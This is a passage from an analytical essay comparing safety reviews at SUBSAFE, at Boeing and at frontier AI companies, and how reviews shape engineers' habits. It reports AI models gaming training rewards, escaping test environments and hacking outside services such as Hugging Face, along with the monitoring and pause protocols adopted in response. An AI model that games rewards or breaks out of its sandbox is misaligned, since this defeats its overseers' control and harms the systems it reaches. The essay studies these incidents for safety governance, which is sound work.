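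The panel did find some progress. Boeing's safety training had become less academic over three years and now used realistic scenarios, and a programme that taught volunteers to explain the safety system to their colleagues was working well. But employees in every kind of role doubted that the new initiatives would last. The panel relied mainly on interviews and rarely gave numbers, so its report is good evidence that fear and confusion existed at Boeing but not of how common they were.

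### Findings since the panel's report

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency is tracking the completion of each one. Boeing's training records show that completing a recommendation does not prove that it worked.

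In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair and closed it again without its four bolts. Boeing had a procedure for recording such removals, but nobody recorded this one. The board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. SUBSAFE's rules address this situation by requiring anyone who disturbs a certified part to document that they restored it.

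In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the unit member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If that is right, the unit member noticed the problem, but a colleague was still willing to push back. The alleged violations date from September 2023 to February 2024, so neither this case nor the missing bolts can show whether the panel's recommendations have helped.

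### Comparing the two

| | SUBSAFE | Boeing's commercial aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Flooding and recovery from it | The whole aircraft, plus a company-wide safety management system |
| Authority | Programme, technical and safety officials can each stop certification | Unit members can withhold approval, but FAA managers sometimes overruled them after agreeing with Boeing |
| Independence | Technical and safety offices are separate from programme managers | A separate unit since 2021, but company supervisors still influence pay and appraisals |
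| Memory of harm | Yearly training about the *Thresher* | Yearly training about the safety management system |
| Commercial pressure | One customer, which sets the requirements | Competition for airline orders, and delivery deadlines |

The difference in scope may help explain why a machinist's mate could describe SUBSAFE when many Boeing employees could not describe their own system. The need to keep the sea out is easier to remember than the parts of a management framework. But Boeing could not have narrowed its scope as the Navy did, because an airliner can crash in many ways. The Navy needed other programmes for fire, weapons and the reactor, and those might be harder to explain.

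Both regimes rely on reviewers from inside the organisation. SUBSAFE's safety office is part of the same command as the programme managers, and the unit members work for Boeing. Organisational separation seems to matter less than whether the people who want the product delivered can affect a reviewer's career or get a decision reversed. However, nobody has published 250 confidential interviews about reprisals in SUBSAFE, so some of the contrast may arise because outsiders have examined Boeing more closely.

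Boeing also had a terrible accident to remember, and it had adopted the safety-culture model of the psychologist James Reason, who believed, unlike Silbey, that an organisation could engineer such a culture. But Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, warned that conversions to safety after a disaster often don't last, and that a safety culture grows gradually from practical measures. The Navy's complacency in the 1980s fits that warning, as do the doubts of Boeing's employees, who had seen the company launch one initiative after another since the crashes.

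A safety regime can survive commercial pressure. Private contractors do much of the Navy's submarine work. In the early 1990s, production fell from five submarines a year to one every two years, and the builder Electric Boat had to cut staff at every level to survive. NASA's team found that clear, well-documented requirements helped the company through this period. However, Electric Boat could not win orders by relaxing the requirements, because the Navy, its only customer, had written them. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, may lose an order to a competitor if it takes longer over safety.

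### Rival explanations

Two histories can't establish that the design of a review made engineers more or less safety-minded. Submarines changed in many other ways after 1963. The *Thresher* investigation led to better valves and a better emergency surfacing system, and designers of each new class drew on experience with earlier ones. Military discipline and the prospect of sailing on the submarines they worked on could also have made people careful without any audits.

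Writers also chose both cases because of how they turned out. Leveson presents SUBSAFE as a success, and Congress ordered the Boeing review because aircraft had crashed. A programme with SUBSAFE's features might have failed elsewhere without anyone writing a book chapter about it. Commercial flying as a whole has become extremely safe with regulators delegating much of their work. Leveson lists commercial aviation alongside the nuclear navy among the industries that have succeeded, in remarks on the oil and gas industry published by the MIT Energy Initiative.

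The quality of safety work also changed a great deal over time in both organisations. SUBSAFE was complacent in 1985. Boeing's work on the 757 and 767 was what the FAA panel calls the "gold standard" in designing flight decks around pilots' abilities. The panel blames reorganisation, downsizing and the relocation of the company's headquarters for the later decline. Certification remained compulsory throughout, so the existence of a mandate can't explain these changes. Management decisions are a more plausible cause, though no one has isolated their effect.

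An AI company faces pressure more like Boeing's than the Navy's. It would also struggle to collect the kind of evidence that SUBSAFE requires. Engineers can test whether a coding assistant asks for permission before it deletes a file, much as a shipyard can test a valve, but they can't verify through testing that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, because no set of tests covers everything users might ask.

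## Reviews and staff conduct at frontier AI companies

The public record on safety reviews and staff conduct at frontier AI companies consists mainly of company policies, incident reports, news stories and an open letter. No published study seems to have measured whether reviews changed how safety-minded the staff are, and no outside panel has interviewed hundreds of employees at one of these companies, as one did at Boeing. The record shows fairly well how the companies review their models and when they have stopped work. It shows much less about ordinary engineers, because executives and safety specialists made most of the decisions it describes.

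### Who tests, who decides and who can object

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, five times between February and July 2026. Under the policy, in-house experts assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. They send their decision, the report and the colleagues' feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who can appoint directors.

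An engineer who objects can therefore get her criticism to the board, but she can't block a release. The board and the Trust don't normally have to approve a Risk Report, but they do if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors already create.

Until July, every Anthropic employee with regular clearance could read the full report. Now the company must show it to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because it considers some of the information too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. This protects secrets, but it also means fewer engineers can check the reasoning behind a decision about a model they built.

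Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It tried a fuller process for its *2025 pilot risk report*, in which an internal stress-testing team and METR, an independent evaluator, each reviewed the company's reasoning. Anthropic published both reviews.

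OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, evaluates the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026).

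Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model's general release.

At all three companies, specialists and senior managers do most of the reviewing, so release reviews are unlikely to make the engineers who build the models more safety-minded.

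### Dropping the promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delays in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

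*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), written by the employee who led the rewrite, defends it partly on the grounds that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. An earlier episode gives this some support. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal, said the extra days had improved the tests, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A longer interval may well produce better tests, but staff could also conclude that the company will relax safety deadlines it misses.

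Some Anthropic employees had apparently taken the old promise seriously. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment for which outsiders should hold the company accountable. If that is accurate, these employees may have internalised the promise or merely trusted it, but management could withdraw it in either case.

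### Work that stopped in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed at least six stoppages or delays during the year. Anthropic disclosed the first three in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| 2026 | What the company did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | Staff saw that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Engineers were building environments faster than the company could check them |
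| July–August | Anthropic paused some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | A break-in by its models, and signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold |
| September | OpenAI paused training again | Another escape from a test environment |
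| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Management wanted better security and alignment first |

Most of these stoppages followed something that had already gone wrong. The public rarely hears when a routine release review delays a launch by a few days, so the list can't show how often that happens.

OpenAI's pause in August comes closest to a review threshold working as intended. On August 7, the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But a few weeks earlier, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down, so it is impossible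 to tell whether the threshold alone would have led to the pause. The delay was a real sacrifice, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI has since released Astra.

Before the break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training runs and tests uncovered, even though the models in them could use tools. It now monitors all training and testing of tool-using models above a set level of capability. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Because her colleagues have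 to justify continuing, an engineer doesn't need the courage to argue for a stop.

Despite the new protections, OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

### A compulsory check on engineers' own work

Anthropic's freeze in April is the closest thing in the public record to a mandatory safety review for the people who build AI. It concerned training environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. A badly built environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic had also found that some training runs accidentally used the model's written reasoning as training material, which could teach a model to hide its thinking.

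During the freeze, Anthropic asked the owners of these environments to test and repair them. Each repaired environment then had to pass a new certification before the company could use it in training again. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, including tasks that didn't work and scoring that a model could exploit.

The certification probably made training safer, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's habits. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automatic system's warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. This was not necessarily carelessness, because the reviewers had a growing backlog and people who see many false alarms start to expect them.

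Anthropic says its wider security effort that spring missed evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. A misconfigured evaluation run by an outside partner led to three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems. Anthropic then searched the records of its own evaluations and found several more configuration errors, though none had led to a breach outside the test environment. If certification had taught engineers to look for such errors everywhere, somebody might have caught these earlier. However, people who took no part in the certification may have built the evaluations, and without figures from before April it is impossible to say whether the errors had become rarer.

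The rollback in February is better evidence of how attentive staff were. They noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They traced the behaviour to other training tasks, went back to an earlier version of the model and gave up three days of work. Anthropic had been building tools to catch this kind of cheating for several model generations, so good routine may have mattered as much as individual vigilance.

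### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November is the most interesting case for the question of habit, because the company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei adds that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

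According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei also announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic accepted a delay that it described as voluntary and costly. If an engineer did the same after a requirement ended, that would be evidence of safety-mindedness. But management made this decision, and it may have had other motives. OpenAI had already paused, AI employees had publicly asked for slower development, and Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a reputation for responsible practices attracts recruits, so the delay may offset some of its own cost.

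### Shortened and missed reviews

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its testing of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had been invited to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's testers now had days to examine a model, compared with months for GPT-4. The company replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Automated tests can be much faster, so the shorter time alone doesn't prove that testing got worse, though the testers' complaints suggest that some of them thought it had.

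Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release. When documentation appears late, outsiders cannot tell whether the review was also late.

Anthropic disclosed a longer lapse in one of its own Risk Reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic assessed and released new models during this period. Its reviewers evidently examined the filters without confirming that they covered every route to the model.

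Disclosing a lapse makes Anthropic look worse than a company that had the same lapse and kept quiet, so comparing companies by the number of lapses they admit would penalize them for being honest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic disclosed, but would not have expected the company to reveal all of them.

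Even a thorough release review can miss what happens before release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies run models internally without some of the safeguards they apply to public versions. Gioino notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged doing this in the tests that led to their summer incidents. Testers switched off the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, which left safety more dependent on the builders' ordinary care.

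### What staff did without a requirement

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which no review procedure required them to sign. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

The letter shows that many employees were willing to express concern publicly. Signing probably carried less risk at some companies than at others. Some senior leaders at Anthropic also signed, so an employee there who signed was unlikely to be defying her boss. Asking a government to slow an industry is also different from asking a manager to postpone one's own project. The data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that his project raised no concerns could have signed such a letter without contradicting himself.

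Other employees have spoken to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios's conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Employees can lose their jobs for talking to a reporter, so doing it is stronger evidence of willingness to act than signing alongside their boss. But alarmed employees have more reason to call a reporter than satisfied ones, and two dozen sources can't show how common the view is.

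Resigning can cost staff even more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned the same spring and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

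More recent departures are harder to interpret, because people may leave safety jobs for reasons other than protest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems, its chief futurist, and a former leader of its safety teams have left.

### Protection for people who report risks

Under California's SB 53, staff with a risk-management role can report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If one of these employees sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

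SB 53 also helps employees whose only protection is the state's general one for reporting violations of law. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a breach of the framework is itself a violation of law. But a company's internal safety policy may go further than its legal framework. Anthropic keeps the two separate, and OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices beyond current legal requirements. An engineer who reports a breach of these extra promises may have to rely on the company's own rules against retaliation.

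In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It applies to former workers and to contractors, whom SB 53 does not protect.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, a board member must receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and the company promises not to retaliate or use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help an engineer who has noticed something odd but isn't ready to accuse anyone. AIWI, an AI whistleblowing organisation, points out that the policy as first published covered only breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and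 left other misconduct to policies that were not public.

The board's updates would be valuable evidence about staff conduct, but Anthropic does not commit to publishing the number of reports, so outsiders can't tell whether employees use the channel.

### Where this conduct comes from

Events explain the timing of the letter better than reviews do. Employees published it about a week after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Organisers may have started collecting signatures before then, but the news would have made that easier. Amodei also attributes his change of mind to events. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he became convinced over a few months that AI development had to slow down, and the first reason he gives is how fast AI had advanced since about the summer.

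Hiring is the most plausible explanation for the resignations. Leike had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, and Kokotajlo had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so both were already concerned when they joined OpenAI. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, a selection effect that the company encourages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention such practices to look like a good cultural fit. If so, hiring brings in fewer safety-minded people than Amodei thinks.

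Resignations then remove some safety-minded staff. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. His move would have made Anthropic's staff slightly more safety-minded on average and OpenAI's slightly less, even though neither company's reviews had changed anyone's attitudes.

The general debate about AI must also have had some influence on employees, who read the same news and essays as everyone else and talk to friends at other companies. It would affect both reviewed and unreviewed engineers.

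Reviews may still have contributed by informing people. An employee who reads an unredacted Risk Report knows more about the company's failures than outsiders do, and the sources who spoke to Axios were worried about the results of internal tests. A review can alarm people who already care about safety without making others care. That effect would be useful, but it depends on companies showing staff the results, which Anthropic now does less freely.

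### Data that could separate the explanations

Anthropic's certification of training environments is a good place to start, because the company must know which environments failed and who built them. For each engineer, it could compare the environments she submitted before April with those she has submitted since, using the first version of each, before reviewers corrected it. Fewer faults in the later ones would show that she had learned something or had better tools. To see whether she had become more careful in general, the company could check evaluations she built but didn't have to certify.

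Records of internal reports could help separate the effect of reviews from the effects of events and public debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that yearly reports rise from 5 to 9 per 100 engineers on teams that face certification, and from 5 to 8 on similar teams that don't. Both groups read about Hugging Face, so 3 of the 4 additional reports probably have nothing to do with certification. Certification accounts for at most the remaining one, and even that could be because managers put their most careful people on the certified teams.

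To rule out hiring as the explanation for safety-minded conduct, a company would need to measure how new employees handle hazards when they arrive and follow the same people for a year or two. If hiring is the explanation, employees who know the systems well enough to spot problems should raise concerns about as readily in their first months as after ten reviews. The company would also have to record whether people who resign had raised concerns and what happened next, because a review that drove away its most conscientious critics could otherwise look harmless.

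Companies should not collect all of this data themselves, because an employee who learned that her employer was matching signatures on an open letter with personnel files would hesitate to sign another. Outside researchers could hold the data and publish only group averages. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's and mainly assess risk. These evaluators might also be able to see what engineers do on work that nobody reviews.

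## Designing reviews that build lasting habits

Companies have to design their reviews now, without data showing which features make engineers more careful. Eight design choices have some support from theory, experiments or other industries, but hardly any of that support comes from measuring the habits of AI engineers. A company that adopts all eight would therefore be testing them, and could learn from recording the results.

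### Starting early, with the team's own product

The best time to review the coding assistant's design is before anyone has built its permission system, when the team can still choose a design that never lets the assistant delete files. Nobody is yet committed to defending a different design, and in laboratory experiments people think more critically about a decision they haven't made yet. Timing matters less for precautions that are easy to add later. Most of the freelancers who left out password security added it when the client asked.

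Deng and colleagues found many researchers calling for documentation of early choices, such as how a team framed its problem and picked its data, because existing tools mostly evaluate a finished model's outputs. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that already look for bias at this stage, so early review is feasible. The main drawback of reviewing early is that the team knows least about its product at that point. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, so companies still need a release gate. They will also spend time reviewing projects that never launch.

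Engineers should work out for themselves how their product could hurt someone. The experiment with vivid stories suggested that a concrete picture of harm makes it harder to answer "none" when a review asks about risks. A general-purpose form can't provide that picture. Only 19 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed proposed a tool for a particular application, field or stage of development, so a company will probably have to write its own prompts. The exercise takes engineers' time, and it works poorly for hazards outside their expertise. The builders of a coding assistant can imagine a wiped database, but they need a biologist to judge whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous.

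### Answering concerns and sharing the reviewing

An engineer who reports a hazard and hears nothing back has little reason to report the next one. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists a lack of follow-up among the common reasons people don't use reporting systems, along with confusing interfaces and fear that someone will use the report against them. Reviewers can explain each decision when they make it, then tell the engineer some months later what became of the hazard, even if they rejected her concern.

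In laboratory experiments, giving people reasons for a task helped them internalise it, though the tasks were much simpler than hazard analysis. The evidence for reporting back is weaker and comes mainly from what people say discourages them. Replies take up reviewers' time, and some reasons involve security details that the company can't share widely. Because catastrophes are rare, reviewers would seldom have an outcome to report and would have to describe near misses or what testers found instead.

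Engineers could also take turns reviewing other teams' projects. An engineer who reviews one project a week for three months completes 13 reviews, which would take her more than three years at four a year. She also sees how little a reviewer can learn from evasive answers on a form. Deng and colleagues describe research by Madaio and colleagues in which practitioners learned responsible AI on the job from mentors and peers. An engineer working beside a permanent reviewer would get similar help. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme has a good record and draws most of its auditors from other sites, but that record could have many other causes.

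Rotating engineers through review duty takes them away from their own products, and beginners miss hazards that a specialist would catch. Engineers who expect to review each other may also be lenient. A company can reduce the last two problems by putting a specialist on every review and never assigning two teams to review each other.

### Power to stop work, and credit for finding hazards

Reviewers who can only comment depend on a product manager to act. If reviewers can stop a launch, a hazard can delay the team's own product, so the team has a reason to look for it early. The best evidence for this is again SUBSAFE, where technical and safety officials can each halt certification. At Meta, privacy teams may lose their authority to delay product launches, according to eMarketer, citing The Information.

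A reviewer doesn't need the power to block a launch over every violation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes three options for when an outside reviewer finds that a company has broken its own safety framework. The company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even the paper's most comprehensive approach requires compliance only in key areas before those actions go ahead. Internal reviewers would be wise to follow the same rule, because colleagues will soon stop respecting someone who blocks a launch over a minor fault such as a missing date.

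The power to stop work can cause delays, and it may also lead engineers to hide hazards from whoever holds it. Kelman's experiment suggests that when a powerful person lacks credibility, people agree with them only while that person is watching. The company should therefore give this power to reviewers whose technical judgement engineers respect, require them to explain each stoppage in writing, and let teams appeal.

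If promotions depend on shipping products, as one product manager complained, crediting engineers for finding hazards would at least reduce the penalty for speaking up, but it seems unlikely to build a lasting habit. Self-determination theory predicts that effort made for a reward will stop when the reward does. Engineers might also pad their logs to earn the reward. A fixed payment per hazard would be the worst version. A better approach would be for promotion panels to ask for one example of a risk the candidate found and what changed as a result, just as they ask about technical achievements, because this treats care as part of engineering skill. Panels would still have to allow for engineers on low-risk products having fewer hazards to find.

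### Just culture

In a just culture, people can report mistakes and risks without fear of punishment, but remain accountable for recklessness and concealment. Dobbe summarises three steps that Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, proposes for building one. First, the organisation designs a process for handling accidents and risky acts, keeps it separate from performance reviews, explains how it reaches judgements, and allows appeals. Second, it decides who takes part, including people who know the work first-hand. Third, it decides who chooses the participants, so that staff don't see the process as imposed by managers.

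Suppose an engineer turns off the coding assistant's confirmation prompt for a demonstration, forgets to turn it back on, and reports this the next day. Under a just culture, a panel that includes other engineers asks why the prompt was so easy to turn off and why nothing warned her. If she had hidden the mistake instead, she could face discipline. The naval shipyard in Portsmouth applied much the same rule.

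Dobbe credits such approaches with improving safety in aviation and healthcare when organisations also encouraged people to share information. The evidence in his chapter is mostly case histories, and he acknowledges that Boeing had a poor safety culture even though its industry is known for a good one. A just culture also has drawbacks. Customers who lost data may think the company is protecting its staff, and someone still has to judge which mistakes were honest. Even if the company promises not to punish people for reporting mistakes, a court could still treat their reports as evidence of what the company knew.

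### Independent auditors, and what staff don't tell them

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that independence protects an audit from the wishes of the people who pay for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI companies to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people moving between the industry and audit firms, in both directions, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company.

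Independence may be hard to combine with expertise. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could do the reviewing. The large accounting firms are experienced in compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while the opposite is true of specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The researchers suggest pairing the two, but warn that reviewers who sell other services to a company, including model evaluations, have a conflict of interest, and some evaluators already work with the companies they would be reviewing.

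It is uncertain whether outside audits change engineers at all. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, but those employees could simply be complying. An audit may have an indirect effect if engineers see it expose a real failure and conclude that the company's rules are serious.

Auditors also depend on staff to tell them what went wrong, and Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves. They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or want to protect their pay. One study found that groups of employees can act dishonestly together when they share a reward, and employees who own stock all gain from a successful launch or a rising share price. Staff may also worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. If a review shows that the company knew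 about a harm and did nothing, the finding could help prove negligence in court.

Proposals for helping staff speak openly include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements allow. Anonymity is difficult to guarantee in a small team. If only three people worked on the permission system, managers can guess that one of them reported its flaws. Auditors could interview everybody on the team for the same length of time and combine findings from several teams before showing them to managers. These steps would hide who spoke, but they would also delay the report and make it less specific.

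### Conflicts between the choices

A review's independence can conflict with engineers' participation in it. Engineers are more likely to adopt a rule's purpose if they help to apply it, and Dobbe recommends participatory audits that involve every level of an organisation and don't punish anyone. But an auditor who works closely with a team may come to share its assumptions. The company can have engineers help find hazards and design fixes, while someone outside the team decides whether the result is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for outside audits, in which companies get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but can't influence the conclusions.

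Sanctions can make people less candid. Homewood and colleagues suggest protecting employees who speak up, but also financial bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. If a team loses money whenever an auditor finds a violation, everyone on it has a reason to keep quiet. A company can reduce this problem by penalising people who conceal a hazard or bypass a block, but never a team that reports its own failure. Giving engineers credit for finding hazards is also difficult, because Dekker wants accident handling kept out of performance reviews. An engineer should be able to cite a hazard she found when she applies for promotion, but the promotion panel should not see reports about her own mistakes.

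Thorough reviews also tire reviewers, and AI-written code has made this much worse. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the average code change submitted by a person roughly doubled in length in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now submits about three times as many lines. Reviewers also checked a smaller share of changes promptly. These are ordinary code reviews, but safety reviewers face the same growth in material to check.

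Meta responded with a system that scores each change for risk and automatically reviews those that seem safe. It has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes, which caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This is weak evidence of the quality of the automatic review, because the system selects low-risk changes. It does suggest that the risk scores are useful for deciding where people should focus.

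Sorting by risk has a drawback for habit formation, since engineers who work only on low-risk products would never practise a serious review. A company could put a few randomly chosen low-risk projects through the full process, which would give those engineers some practice and show how often the sorting misses a hazard.

### When an AI model fills in the form

Current and former Meta employees told NPR (2025) that the company's privacy reviews had been compulsory since its 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Internal documents showed that Meta planned to have AI do most risk reviews, except in the European Union. Heise's *Internal documents* puts the share at up to 90% of privacy and integrity reviews. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for "novel and complex issues", but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of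 AI safety and risks to young people. IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* adds that a person takes over when the automated review flags an issue or doesn't cover an area. Meta's AI now also pre-fills review documents and points out legal requirements and early risks, according to Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*.

This kind of automation could make products safer by finding hazards earlier and applying rules more consistently. But it also removes the step most likely to teach engineers something, which is thinking of hazards on their own.

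An experiment in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) shows how readily people accept an AI-drafted assessment. In it, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. One AI tool suggested attacks, another judged whether the chatbot had failed, and a third drafted the report. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. When the judging tool flagged a failure, they chose the same failure category as the tool 96% of the time. One student wrote of working with the tools, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

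The average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI help. The students judged success themselves while seeing the AI's verdict, so part of the increase may reflect more generous marking. Still, the tool that suggested attacks seems less harmful to learning than the one that wrote reports. When students had access to suggestions but wrote their own attacks, 12.9% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% when they had no help. Some students said the examples had taught them new tactics, though others felt the suggestions narrowed their thinking. Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to reason with from help that does the reasoning for them.

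In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), participants generally wanted to come up with their own ideas before consulting an AI tool. The 54 participants worked in ten teams, half of them with a tool that gave hints on request. Teams assessing a companion chatbot listed 96 risks with the tool and 80 without it, and outside raters judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. For a system that allocates kidneys to patients, teams listed 46 risks with the tool and 42 without it, with little difference in quality. One participant said that when time was short, they became "less critical of what the tool said".

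Teams that used the tool for the companion chatbot were also less anxious about it afterward and more willing to recommend it to friends and family. They had listed more risks, so their confidence may have been justified. But a company that wants vigilant engineers shouldn't assume that a reassuring assessment is a good one. The researchers recruited strangers instead of existing teams, and only six teams assessed the chatbot and four the kidney system, so one unusually lively group could have affected the results.

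Engineers are losing practice in programming too. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 82% of software engineers reported spending less time writing code, and their work had shifted from creating code to checking it. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of practitioners named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem, and 64% named declining skills. Almost all of the 20 people interviewed for that study said they learned about unfamiliar work before delegating it to AI. The password experiments showed that such self-descriptions deserve caution.

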